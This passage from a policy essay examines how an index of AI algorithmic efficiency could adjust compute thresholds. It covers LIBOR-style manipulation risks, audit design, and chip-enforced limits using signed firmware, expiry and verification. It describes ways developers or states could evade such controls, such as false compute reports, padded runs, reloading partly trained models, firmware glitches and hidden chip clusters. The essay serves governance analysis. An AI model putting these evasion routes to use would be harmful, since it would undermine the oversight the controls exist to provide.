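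Suppose five developers have each matched a model that took 10^25 FLOP on the base date, using 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the index follows the most efficient developer, it stands at 5 and the threshold falls to 2 × 10^24. If that developer falsely reports 4 × 10^24, the index follows the next most efficient developer and the threshold rises to 3 × 10^24. An index based on the median developer is harder to manipulate, since the threshold would be 4 × 10^24 with or without the false report. But the most efficient developer, the one regulators most need to know about, could then match the original model with half the threshold compute and stay out of scope.

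Some companies would gain from the opposite error. A company whose models are all far above the threshold has to comply anyway, and an index that is too high would also bring its smaller rivals into scope. Companies also like to tell investors that they trained a strong model cheaply, which gives them a reason to understate compute. An index body therefore can't correct developers' figures by assuming they are always skewed in the same direction.

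Governments would have similar motives under a treaty, since a lower threshold can stop one country's training runs and spare another's. Either side might appoint loyal statisticians or refuse to release data that helped the other.

### What happened to LIBOR

Banks faced the same kind of temptation with LIBOR, the London Inter-Bank Offered Rate. LIBOR was a set of interest rates meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another, and lenders around the world used it to set the interest on loans and other contracts. HM Treasury's *The Wheatley Review of LIBOR* (2012) put the value of those contracts at $300 trillion or more. On $300 trillion, a change of a hundredth of a percentage point shifts $30 billion a year from one side of the contracts to the other.

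Every working day, each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m. The compilers dropped the highest and lowest estimates and averaged the rest. Banks didn't have to base their estimates on actual loans, and for many currencies and loan lengths there were hardly any loans. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran the process, and the banks that supplied the estimates also helped oversee it.

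Banks had two reasons to give false answers. Their traders could profit from a small movement in LIBOR, and during the financial crisis banks wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a high answer, which suggested that other banks didn't trust them. The FSA, Britain's financial regulator at the time, fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012 for both kinds of misconduct, and American authorities fined it another $360 million. Barclays had no specific controls on its answers until December 2009. Its staff had raised problems with the compliance department three times, and each time the department failed to deal with them.

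Wheatley thought LIBOR could be repaired. His review recommended a new administrator, legal regulation of the banks' submissions and outside audits. It also recommended abolishing the rates that had too few loans behind them, and publishing each bank's submissions after three months instead of daily, so that banks would have less reason to worry about how their submissions looked.

But the reforms couldn't create more loans. By 2017 British regulators doubted that LIBOR could continue without active markets behind it, according to the Bank of England's *The end of LIBOR* (2024). The last LIBOR rates appeared on 30 September 2024, after lenders had moved to rates based on better data. An AI index could fail in the same way if developers don't disclose their post-training compute, because even an honest and well-run body would have to guess at it.

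Prosecutors also struggled to punish individuals. Tom Hayes, a former trader, spent five and a half years in prison for rigging LIBOR, as CCRC's *Supreme Court quashes City traders’ fraud convictions* recounts. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed his conviction and that of another trader, Carlo Palombo. The trial judges had told juries that, as a matter of law, a submission influenced by trading interests couldn't be honest. 5SAH's *Supreme Court Judgment & Central Legal Errors* (2025) explains that the juries should have decided whether the submissions were honest. Because it is much easier to prove that a record is false than that an opinion is dishonest, an index body should ask developers for records, such as chip-hours and the amount of training text, rather than for their own estimates of their efficiency gains.

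### Which financial rules carry over

IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, responded to the scandal with 19 recommendations, the *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013). The EU then made similar rules binding in *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), known as the Benchmarks Regulation. As written, neither would apply to an AI index. The regulation covers indexes used in financial products, and both sets of rules exempt statistics that public authorities produce for policy, such as inflation figures. Legislators would have to copy the useful parts into a new law.

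Most of the conduct rules would need little change. IOSCO recommends that the pay of staff who calculate a benchmark should not depend on its level. The Benchmarks Regulation requires administrators to use verifiable data and to keep records for five years in enough detail for someone to repeat the calculation. The most important benchmarks need an outside audit every year. Whoever investigates a complaint must be independent of the staff who made the decision.

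The regulation also lets the authority order banks to supply data, including banks that have never done so, if a critical benchmark may stop being representative because banks are leaving the panel. An order lasts up to a year, and the authority can extend it to a maximum of five years in total. An AI index would need this power even more, and the duty to report should be permanent, since a developer that stops reporting may well have a new method to hide.

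IOSCO's central requirement, that benchmarks rest on real transactions between independent buyers and sellers, is harder to transfer because nobody trades algorithmic efficiency. Wheatley warned that in a thin market, even a few real trades at unusual prices could move a rate. An AI developer could similarly make its methods look half as efficient by adding 10^25 FLOP of pointless training to a 10^25 FLOP run. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, this would cost about $7 million, which a large company might consider cheap if it kept several smaller models out of scope. The best substitute for a market transaction is probably a training experiment run by somebody with no stake in the result.

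### Choosing a body

None of the likely candidates has good access to data, independence and the right expertise all at once.

| Body | Access to data | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, with its scientific panel and Joint Research Centre | Legal power to request documents from developers | Also enforces the threshold, and governments lobby it | Broad, but with a small evaluation team |
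| National AI safety institutes | Some test models before release, mostly by agreement | Each answers to its own government | Strong in testing, less so in measuring training efficiency |
| Independent researchers such as Epoch AI | Mostly public information | Free of governments, but dependent on funders | Strong in measuring progress |
| Technical body in the MIRI draft treaty | Would monitor all legal runs above 10^22 FLOP | The United States and China could veto its decisions | Would have to recruit |

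The Commission has the strongest legal powers of the existing bodies. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training methods and compute, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. The Commission's scientific panel has 60 experts, appointed in June for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They send alerts about risky models and advise the Commission on how to classify and evaluate models.

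Members of the EU's scientific panel can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The rule wouldn't by itself stop a member from joining a developer afterwards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that at least 80% of the experts must come from the EU and its close European partners. That suits an EU law, but neither the US nor China would let such a panel set a limit on its own laboratories.

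The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published work on measuring capability. *A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), one of six outside studies in its collection, combines several benchmarks into a single score and compares it with a reference model's score. The enforcement authority would choose the reference model on legal and policy grounds as well as scientific ones. Choosing an index's base date and tests also involves legal and policy judgment, so there is a good case for giving those choices to people who do not enforce the threshold.

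Safety institutes might get better access to unreleased models than a university could, but a government that wants its own companies to win can pressure its institute. Epoch AI has more experience than most organizations in estimating algorithmic progress. It can't compel anyone to hand over records, though, and a legal index would need secure funding that doesn't come from the companies it measures.

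The MIRI draft's technical body would have the best data, but none on runs too small to need approval. Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to be able to check compliance independently, and accept that verification could leak sensitive information. If each government calculated its own index from the same records, any dispute would be about methods rather than whose data to believe.

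The EU should divide the work. The Joint Research Centre could collect the data and publish the index, outside teams could make the estimates, and the scientific panel could review the method. The Commission would keep its power over the threshold but have no say in the index. Under a treaty, American and Chinese teams should run the main experiments together, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured nuclear tests in 1988.

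### An audit, step by step

Nobody appears to have proposed a full audit for an index of algorithmic efficiency. The procedure suggested here borrows from the financial rules where they fit.

The body would publish its method, including how it counts compute and combines estimates, before collecting the year's data. This would prevent officials from choosing a method after seeing which one gave the answer they wanted. But developers would know what to manipulate, and the body would be stuck with any mistake in the method for a year.

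Developers would next submit their records, and auditors would calculate compute by the two methods that Erben and colleagues describe, one based on the model's size and training data and the other on chip use. For a model with 140 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens, the first method gives 1.008 × 10^25 FLOP. If the records show 10,000 A100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, the second gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, within 4% of the first figure. If the second figure were twice as large, the auditors would ask what the other half of the compute was for. This check would catch many false reports, but it requires confidential records and can't detect a run on undeclared chips.

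Separate teams would then each retrain reference models of several sizes, using both a standard training recipe from the base date and a current one, and plot performance against compute. If the old recipe needs 10^23 FLOP to reach a score that the new one reaches with 3.3 × 10^22, efficiency has tripled. Because the teams do the training themselves, no developer can make the models underperform.

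At Heim and Koessler's prices, the computing for runs of 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP with both recipes would cost each team about $155,000, or roughly $780,000 for five teams. Adding a run of 10^24 FLOP with each recipe would raise the five-team total to $7.8 million. The larger runs may be worth the money, because some methods help much more at scale. Under the MIRI draft, the auditors would need approval for their own experiments above 10^22 FLOP and couldn't run any above 10^24 FLOP.

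An index based only on published recipes would leave out the companies' secret improvements. To include them, a team could work inside a company's offices, on computers from which it couldn't copy anything. The company might give the team an inferior recipe, so auditors would check that the recipe reproduced results in the company's earlier records. Companies would strongly resist such visits, which are probably the hardest part of the audit to put into law.

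Secret test questions would stop developers from training on the answers. The proposal in the Joint Research Centre's collection uses public benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, which don't prevent this. But outsiders can't judge the quality of secret questions, and a developer that runs the test on its own servers sees them all. The body would have to test models on its own machines, write new questions each year and keep enough old ones to compare results over time. It could publish the retired questions for others to check.

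Each team would make its own estimate, and the body would take the median. Suppose five teams estimate that efficiency has grown by factors of 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 6. The median is 3. If the highest estimate were 60 instead of 6, the median would still be 3, but the mean would rise from 3.5 to 14.3.

Wheatley rejected a median for LIBOR because a single bank could then move the rate further than under the existing average. A median of the teams' estimates carries the same risk. If the middle team raised its estimate from 3 to 10, the median would rise to 4, and a threshold that started at 10^25 would fall to 2.5 × 10^24 instead of 3.3 × 10^24. That risk seems acceptable because estimates of algorithmic progress differ by far more than banks' estimates of interest rates did. But five teams cost about five times as much as one and offer little protection against a flaw in a test that all of them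 use.

The body also needs a rule for correcting mistakes. Suppose it publishes an index of 2 and later finds it should have been 3. The threshold was 5 × 10^24 when it should have been 3.3 × 10^24, and a company has meanwhile trained a model with 4 × 10^24. The company complied with the published threshold, so it shouldn't face a penalty. The corrected threshold should apply only to training runs that begin after the correction, although a regulator could still ask for a late report on the model. This rule protects developers from retroactive changes, but it leaves some models under a threshold known to be wrong.

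Finally, developers and governments should be able to appeal to people who had no part in the calculation. Appeals should only consider whether the body used false data or departed from its published method, since otherwise every unwelcome result would reopen the choice of method. A 60-day limit for deciding an appeal would be long enough to repeat a calculation but not to retrain many models. The new threshold should stay in force during the appeal, or developers would appeal just to delay it.

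Under a treaty, the United States and China could each name one member of the appeal panel and agree on a third before any dispute began. If they left the third seat empty until someone appealed, either could stall the case by rejecting every candidate.

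## What changes when chips enforce the threshold

A developer who thinks a published threshold is wrong can keep training while appealing and risk a fine, but if chips enforce the threshold, the run stops. Whoever can change the number on the chips, or prevent others from changing it, therefore has far more power than a regulator who publishes a threshold.

### Counting one run across many chips

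FlexHEG puts an AI chip and a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside a sealed casing. If somebody opens the casing, sensors detect it and the guarantee processor's secret keys are deleted. The AI chip can also be destroyed, for example by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives a training limit as one of the most basic rules such a processor could enforce. The processor would block any operation that took a training run over the limit. The rule is part of the processor's firmware, its built-in software, and the processor accepts new firmware only with valid cryptographic signatures from the required parties.

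A large run uses thousands of chips that exchange results, so a chip that counted only its own operations would never reach the limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the same series, proposes that each processor keep a log of every chip that has contributed to its data, with a separate count of operations for each. The processor sends the log with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher count wherever two entries for the same chip differ.

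Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a single running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it receives to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. A log with a separate entry for each chip gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, this log takes up about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data these chips normally exchange.

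An owner could still try to hide earlier work by exporting a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose that auditors check incoming data, or that the processor delay it. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten restarts and at least 30 months.

Counting all the compute ever used on a model causes a problem when the threshold falls. A developer may have lawfully used 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a model when the limit was 10^24. If the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^23, the model's logged total already exceeds it, and the chips would block any further fine-tuning, including fine-tuning meant to make the model safer. The new rule would need an exemption for older models.

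### How far the hardware has got

As of late 2026, nobody can buy a chip that enforces a compute threshold. Ansari rates both on-chip operation counting and the full FlexHEG design as still needing research and development. Nvidia's H100 has counters that record operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and they offer little protection against a determined owner. An early FlexHEG prototype measured power consumption instead of counting operations. Manufacturers of commercial AI chips do not design them to resist physical attacks, according to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). A government breaking a treaty would have the chips in its own buildings, where it could attack them physically.

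Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. They also estimated that chips with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier training after a manufacturer starts work. If work started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the older ones between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Adding processors to existing servers might take two to four years if it proved straightforward. Ramiah and colleagues, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), expect that firmware updates could bring a simpler licensing scheme to existing chips within a year. But attackers can sometimes bypass firmware checks with a well-timed jolt of voltage.

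The US Congress is still debating a much simpler mechanism, one that would only show where exported chips are. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Congressman Bill Foster that it could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In mid-November, legislators were negotiating the proposal as part of the annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version passed in committee would give the government a year to require a security mechanism, and that periodic inspections would satisfy that requirement.

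Enforcement built into new chips also doesn't affect existing ones. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, none of which has a guarantee processor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that a falling threshold makes hidden chips much harder to deal with than known ones. Known chips can be monitored individually at any threshold. A hidden facility with 10,000 H100 chips usually has conspicuous cooling equipment, but 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from outside.

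### Signatures and expiry dates

Aarne and Petrie start with a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, whose public keys the manufacturer installs in every guarantee processor. A new rule needs all of their signatures. Each version of the firmware also expires, for example after three months, and the owner must then install a newer one.

If the firmware had no expiry date, an owner who disliked a lower threshold could keep using the old version. Sending the chips an order to stop wouldn't help, because the owner could block the message. The drawback of relying on expiry is that a lower threshold can take effect late. If the approvers sign a cut the day after an owner installs firmware that expires in three months, that owner can go on training under the old threshold for almost three months. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it grows only 1.3-fold in that time,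 so the delay hardly matters for a routine cut, but it could matter a great deal after a dangerous discovery.

Petrie and Aarne suggest separate operating licences that specify the oldest firmware version a chip may use. States could renew the licences more often than the firmware. One-way data links could deliver them to isolated data centres without letting any information out.

If the approvers can't agree on a new version before the old one expires, every chip locks. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the old version. Approvers could then cheat by publicly signing a stricter rule while secretly signing an extension of the old one for their own data centres. One remedy is to keep each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers every signature and won't produce two that conflict.

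How well extensions work depends on the number of approvers. With five, any one can block a new threshold, and any three can extend the old one. With three, any two can demand concessions from the third by threatening to let all the chips lock. With only two, such as the United States and China, a majority requires both. If an extension needs both signatures, either state can shut down every chip covered by the agreement by withholding its signature, but if it needs only one, either state can keep the old threshold in force indefinitely.

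An expired chip might fall back to a baseline instead of locking. The baseline would be a restrictive set of rules that always allows small computations, and perhaps running models that the approvers have declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. A baseline would make a failed negotiation much less disastrous, but if it had a bug, nobody could force owners to install a repair.

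Even a bug-free baseline would become laxer as algorithms improved. If it allows runs of up to 10^23 FLOP and efficiency triples every year, then after 2.1 years a 10^23 run matches one that originally took 10^24 FLOP, and the approvers can't withdraw the permission. An indexed threshold also can't usefully fall below the baseline, because owners could let their firmware expire and train under the baseline instead.

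### Voting, limits on later rules, and ratchets

A supermajority vote would stop any single state from blocking a change. If a new rule needs seven votes out of ten, it takes four votes to block it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a majority that large, because the others could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip mainly used by one rival. States might accept being outvoted if they were unsure which of them would be. Such uncertainty seems unlikely for a compute threshold, since each government knows roughly which training runs it is planning.

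Firmware could also restrict what later firmware may contain. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define fairness between states precisely enough for a chip to check it. A numerical limit is much easier to write. For example, a processor can check that a new threshold is at least half the previous one by comparing two numbers.

Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be among the more feasible restrictions. It doesn't need forced updates, because owners will install updates that give them more freedom and ignore the rest. They imagine governments using a ratchet after a serious AI incident, first banning most large computations and then allowing particular kinds as governments learn which are safe.

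A ratchet can't lower the threshold through updates, because every cut is a new restriction. An owner whose chips allow 10^24 FLOP has no reason to install firmware that allows only 3.3 × 10^23. A ratchet can also leave security flaws open, since an owner who benefits from a loophole won't install the fix.

### Three ways to deliver a new number

The approvers could sign a dated schedule once and store it in the firmware. It might set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP in the first year, 3.3 × 10^23 in the second and 1.1 × 10^23 in the third. The chip would then need only a reliable clock. Petrie and Aarne mention timing licences with a counter of working cycles instead of a clock, but that would suit a schedule badly, because a chip left unused for a year would still apply the previous year's threshold.

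Petrie and colleagues describe a similar idea, which they call binding commitments. An owner commits its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, can't revoke the commitment, and can prove to others that it exists. Two rival states could each commit to the same three-year schedule without creating a joint rule-making body.

With a **signed index value**, the firmware contains the formula, and an index body signs a new figure each year. If the body signs 3, the chip divides 10^24 by 3. The approvers choose the formula and the key holder at the start, and power then passes to the index body and anyone who can pressure it. Someone who stole the key and signed a value of 1,000 could cut the threshold to 10^21 on every chip that received that value. It would be safer if several measurement teams each signed an estimate and the chip used the median.

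Under the remaining method, the approvers sign a **new rule for every change**, as in Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme.

| Method | Who can block a cut | What happens if nobody agrees | How an error is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated schedule | Nobody, once it is signed | The threshold keeps falling | All approvers sign a new schedule |
| Signed index value | The index body, by withholding a value | The last value stays, unless the formula has another default | The index body signs a corrected value |
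| New rule for every change | Any approver | A majority extends the old threshold, or the chips lock | All approvers sign again |

The firmware containing a schedule or formula expires, so a majority would still have to keep extending it. A state normally gains nothing by refusing, because chips lock when the firmware expires and can't train at all. But if expired chips instead fall back to a baseline that allows larger runs than the schedule does, states that want a looser limit could get one by letting the firmware expire. The schedule should therefore stop falling when it reaches the baseline.

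Suppose one state wants to train a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in the second year and its rival wants to prevent this. If every cut needs a new rule, the first state refuses to sign, the threshold stays at 10^24 and the run goes ahead. With a stored schedule, the threshold drops automatically to 3.3 × 10^23 on the scheduled date. The first state then needs its rival's signature to raise it, and the rival can refuse or ask for something in return.

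A formula in an ordinary treaty shifts bargaining power in the same way, but a state can break an ordinary treaty by continuing its training run. If chips enforce the threshold, the state would have to tamper with its own chips or build unprotected ones. It would have more reason to do so every year that the schedule ran ahead of actual algorithmic progress.

A ratchet could work if the schedule of threshold cuts were stored on the chips from the start, because later updates would only slow the cuts and owners would gladly install them. However, nobody could speed up the cuts if algorithms improved faster than the schedule's drafters expected.

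### An index that is wrong by a factor of three

Suppose an agreement begins with the 10^24 FLOP limit from the MIRI draft. After two years, the index body signs an index value of 9, and the chips lower the threshold to 1.1 × 10^23. Two months later, auditors discover that the value should have been 3 and the threshold 3.3 × 10^23. By then, the chips have already stopped a medical research group's run, planned at 2 × 10^23, a little over halfway through.

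With a **signed index value**, the index body signs the corrected 3. The research group wants the correction, so it installs the new value at once and resumes from its last saved copy. Chips have to reject outdated index values, or owners would reload last year's to get a higher threshold. But a chip that accepted only values higher than the last one would also reject the correction, so it should compare serial numbers instead.

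If the states use a **new rule for every change**, all the approvers have to sign again to correct the 1.1 × 10^23 threshold, which they signed relying on the index. A government whose rival's project has stopped may delay signing. A majority can keep the chips running, but only by extending the wrong threshold.

A dated schedule has no index to correct, but its drafters could make the equivalent mistake by assuming threefold progress a year when efficiency was growing only 1.7-fold a year, or threefold every two years. Everyone who approved the schedule would have to sign a slower one, and if one of them refused, the error would grow. The following year, the schedule would allow 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP when the correct figure was 1.9 × 10^23, making the limit 5.2 times too low.

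The opposite mistake is harder to undo, because no later update would remove models that have already been trained. Suppose the index body signs an index value of 3 when the true value is 9, so the chips allow 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^23. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100 chips, a cluster of 1,000 could complete a run at the mistaken threshold in about four days. An owner who doesn't want the correction can put it off until the chips' licence expires. By then, the cluster could finish more than 20 such runs under a three-month licence, or one or two under a weekly licence.

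For a ban on dangerous training, this is a reason to choose the lower threshold when measurements conflict, but only if the index body can quickly raise it again. If every approver must sign an increase, a threshold mistakenly set too low could stay in place for years.

### A capped formula that approvers can suspend

Petrie and Aarne's update process can require different numbers of signatures for different changes. Rewriting the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a number within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. States could use this to combine a formula with some human control.

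Suppose five approvers all sign firmware that calculates the threshold from the median of several teams' estimates. The chips cap cuts to the threshold at a factor of two per year. Three approvers can suspend a cut for six months, but raising the threshold or changing the formula requires all five.

In the wrong-index example, the cap would have held the threshold at 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, when the correct figure was 3.3 × 10^23. The medical group's run would have finished, and the approvers would have had six months to check the measurement before the next cut took effect.

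How the system behaves depends largely on how many signatures a suspension needs. If one is enough, every state again has a veto over cuts. If all five must sign, a state that benefits from an error can stop the others from suspending the cut. Three is a reasonable compromise. If the United States and China are the only approvers, there is no number between one and all, but they might let either government suspend a cut if most of the measurement teams agreed that the index was doubtful.

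The chips should also reject a second suspension immediately after the first. Otherwise three states could freeze the threshold permanently by signing one six-month suspension after another. Those states might also sign a secret suspension for their own data centres, so suspensions need the same numbered signatures as extensions.

This design handles an exaggerated index better than any of the three simple methods, but it is more complicated, and a mistake in its firmware could affect every chip.

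### Why verification may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie think states may do better to use the chips only for verification. The guarantee processor would produce signed proof that a run had used less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the model or the exact figure. It wouldn't block anything, so if a state broke the limit or stopped providing proof, the rest would respond by other means, probably including abandoning the limit themselves.

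Their main argument is that a state could gain more by cheating when chips enforce the rules than under a verification-based agreement. With chip enforcement, a state might secretly find a flaw that unlocked large numbers of its own chips. Its rivals' chips would still be bound by the rules, and it could refuse to sign any update that would free them. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could start racing as soon as they detected the violation, so the cheat would have less time to build a lead.

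Aarne and Petrie express this in a simple model of two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A state has no reason to cheat if

W × (1 − c) × p < 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat wins it. They take W as 1.5 and c as 10%. The agreement is then stable as long as p is below 74%. If the rival can respond quickly and p is 60%, cheating is worth 0.81 and doesn't pay. If the rival's chips are locked and p is 80%, it is worth 1.08 and does.

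These numbers are only illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. If winning is worth 2, the agreement holds only when p is below 56%. Aarne and Petrie also admit that treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe may make cheating look less tempting than it is.

A weakness of verification is that every state keeps many unrestricted chips, so all of them can switch to forbidden training immediately if the agreement collapses. Rules enforced by chips would be more stable than verification if a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours. Aarne and Petrie didn't find such an advantage plausible in April 2025, though faster AI research would make it more plausible.

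Verification hardware is also easier to build. Enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can get past the rules, while verification only requires that inspectors can see signs of tampering afterwards. Ansari argues that this is the right standard for a treaty anyway, and compares it to nuclear inspections.

Verification would also make a threshold much easier to correct, because the number would be in a published notice instead of the firmware. The parties could still calculate the number by formula, but if the index turned out to be wrong by a factor of three, they could issue a new notice, and no chip would have stopped a run in the meantime. This is a strong reason to begin with verification while estimates of yearly progress differ so widely.

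Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could combine the two approaches by blocking especially dangerous kinds of training outright and relying on verification for the rest. For example, chips might block any run above 10^25 FLOP, while an indexed threshold starting at 10^24 FLOP would require proof of compliance but not be programmed into the chips. Lowering the 10^25 limit would still take every approver's signature, but an error in the index could no longer shut down a run below that limit.
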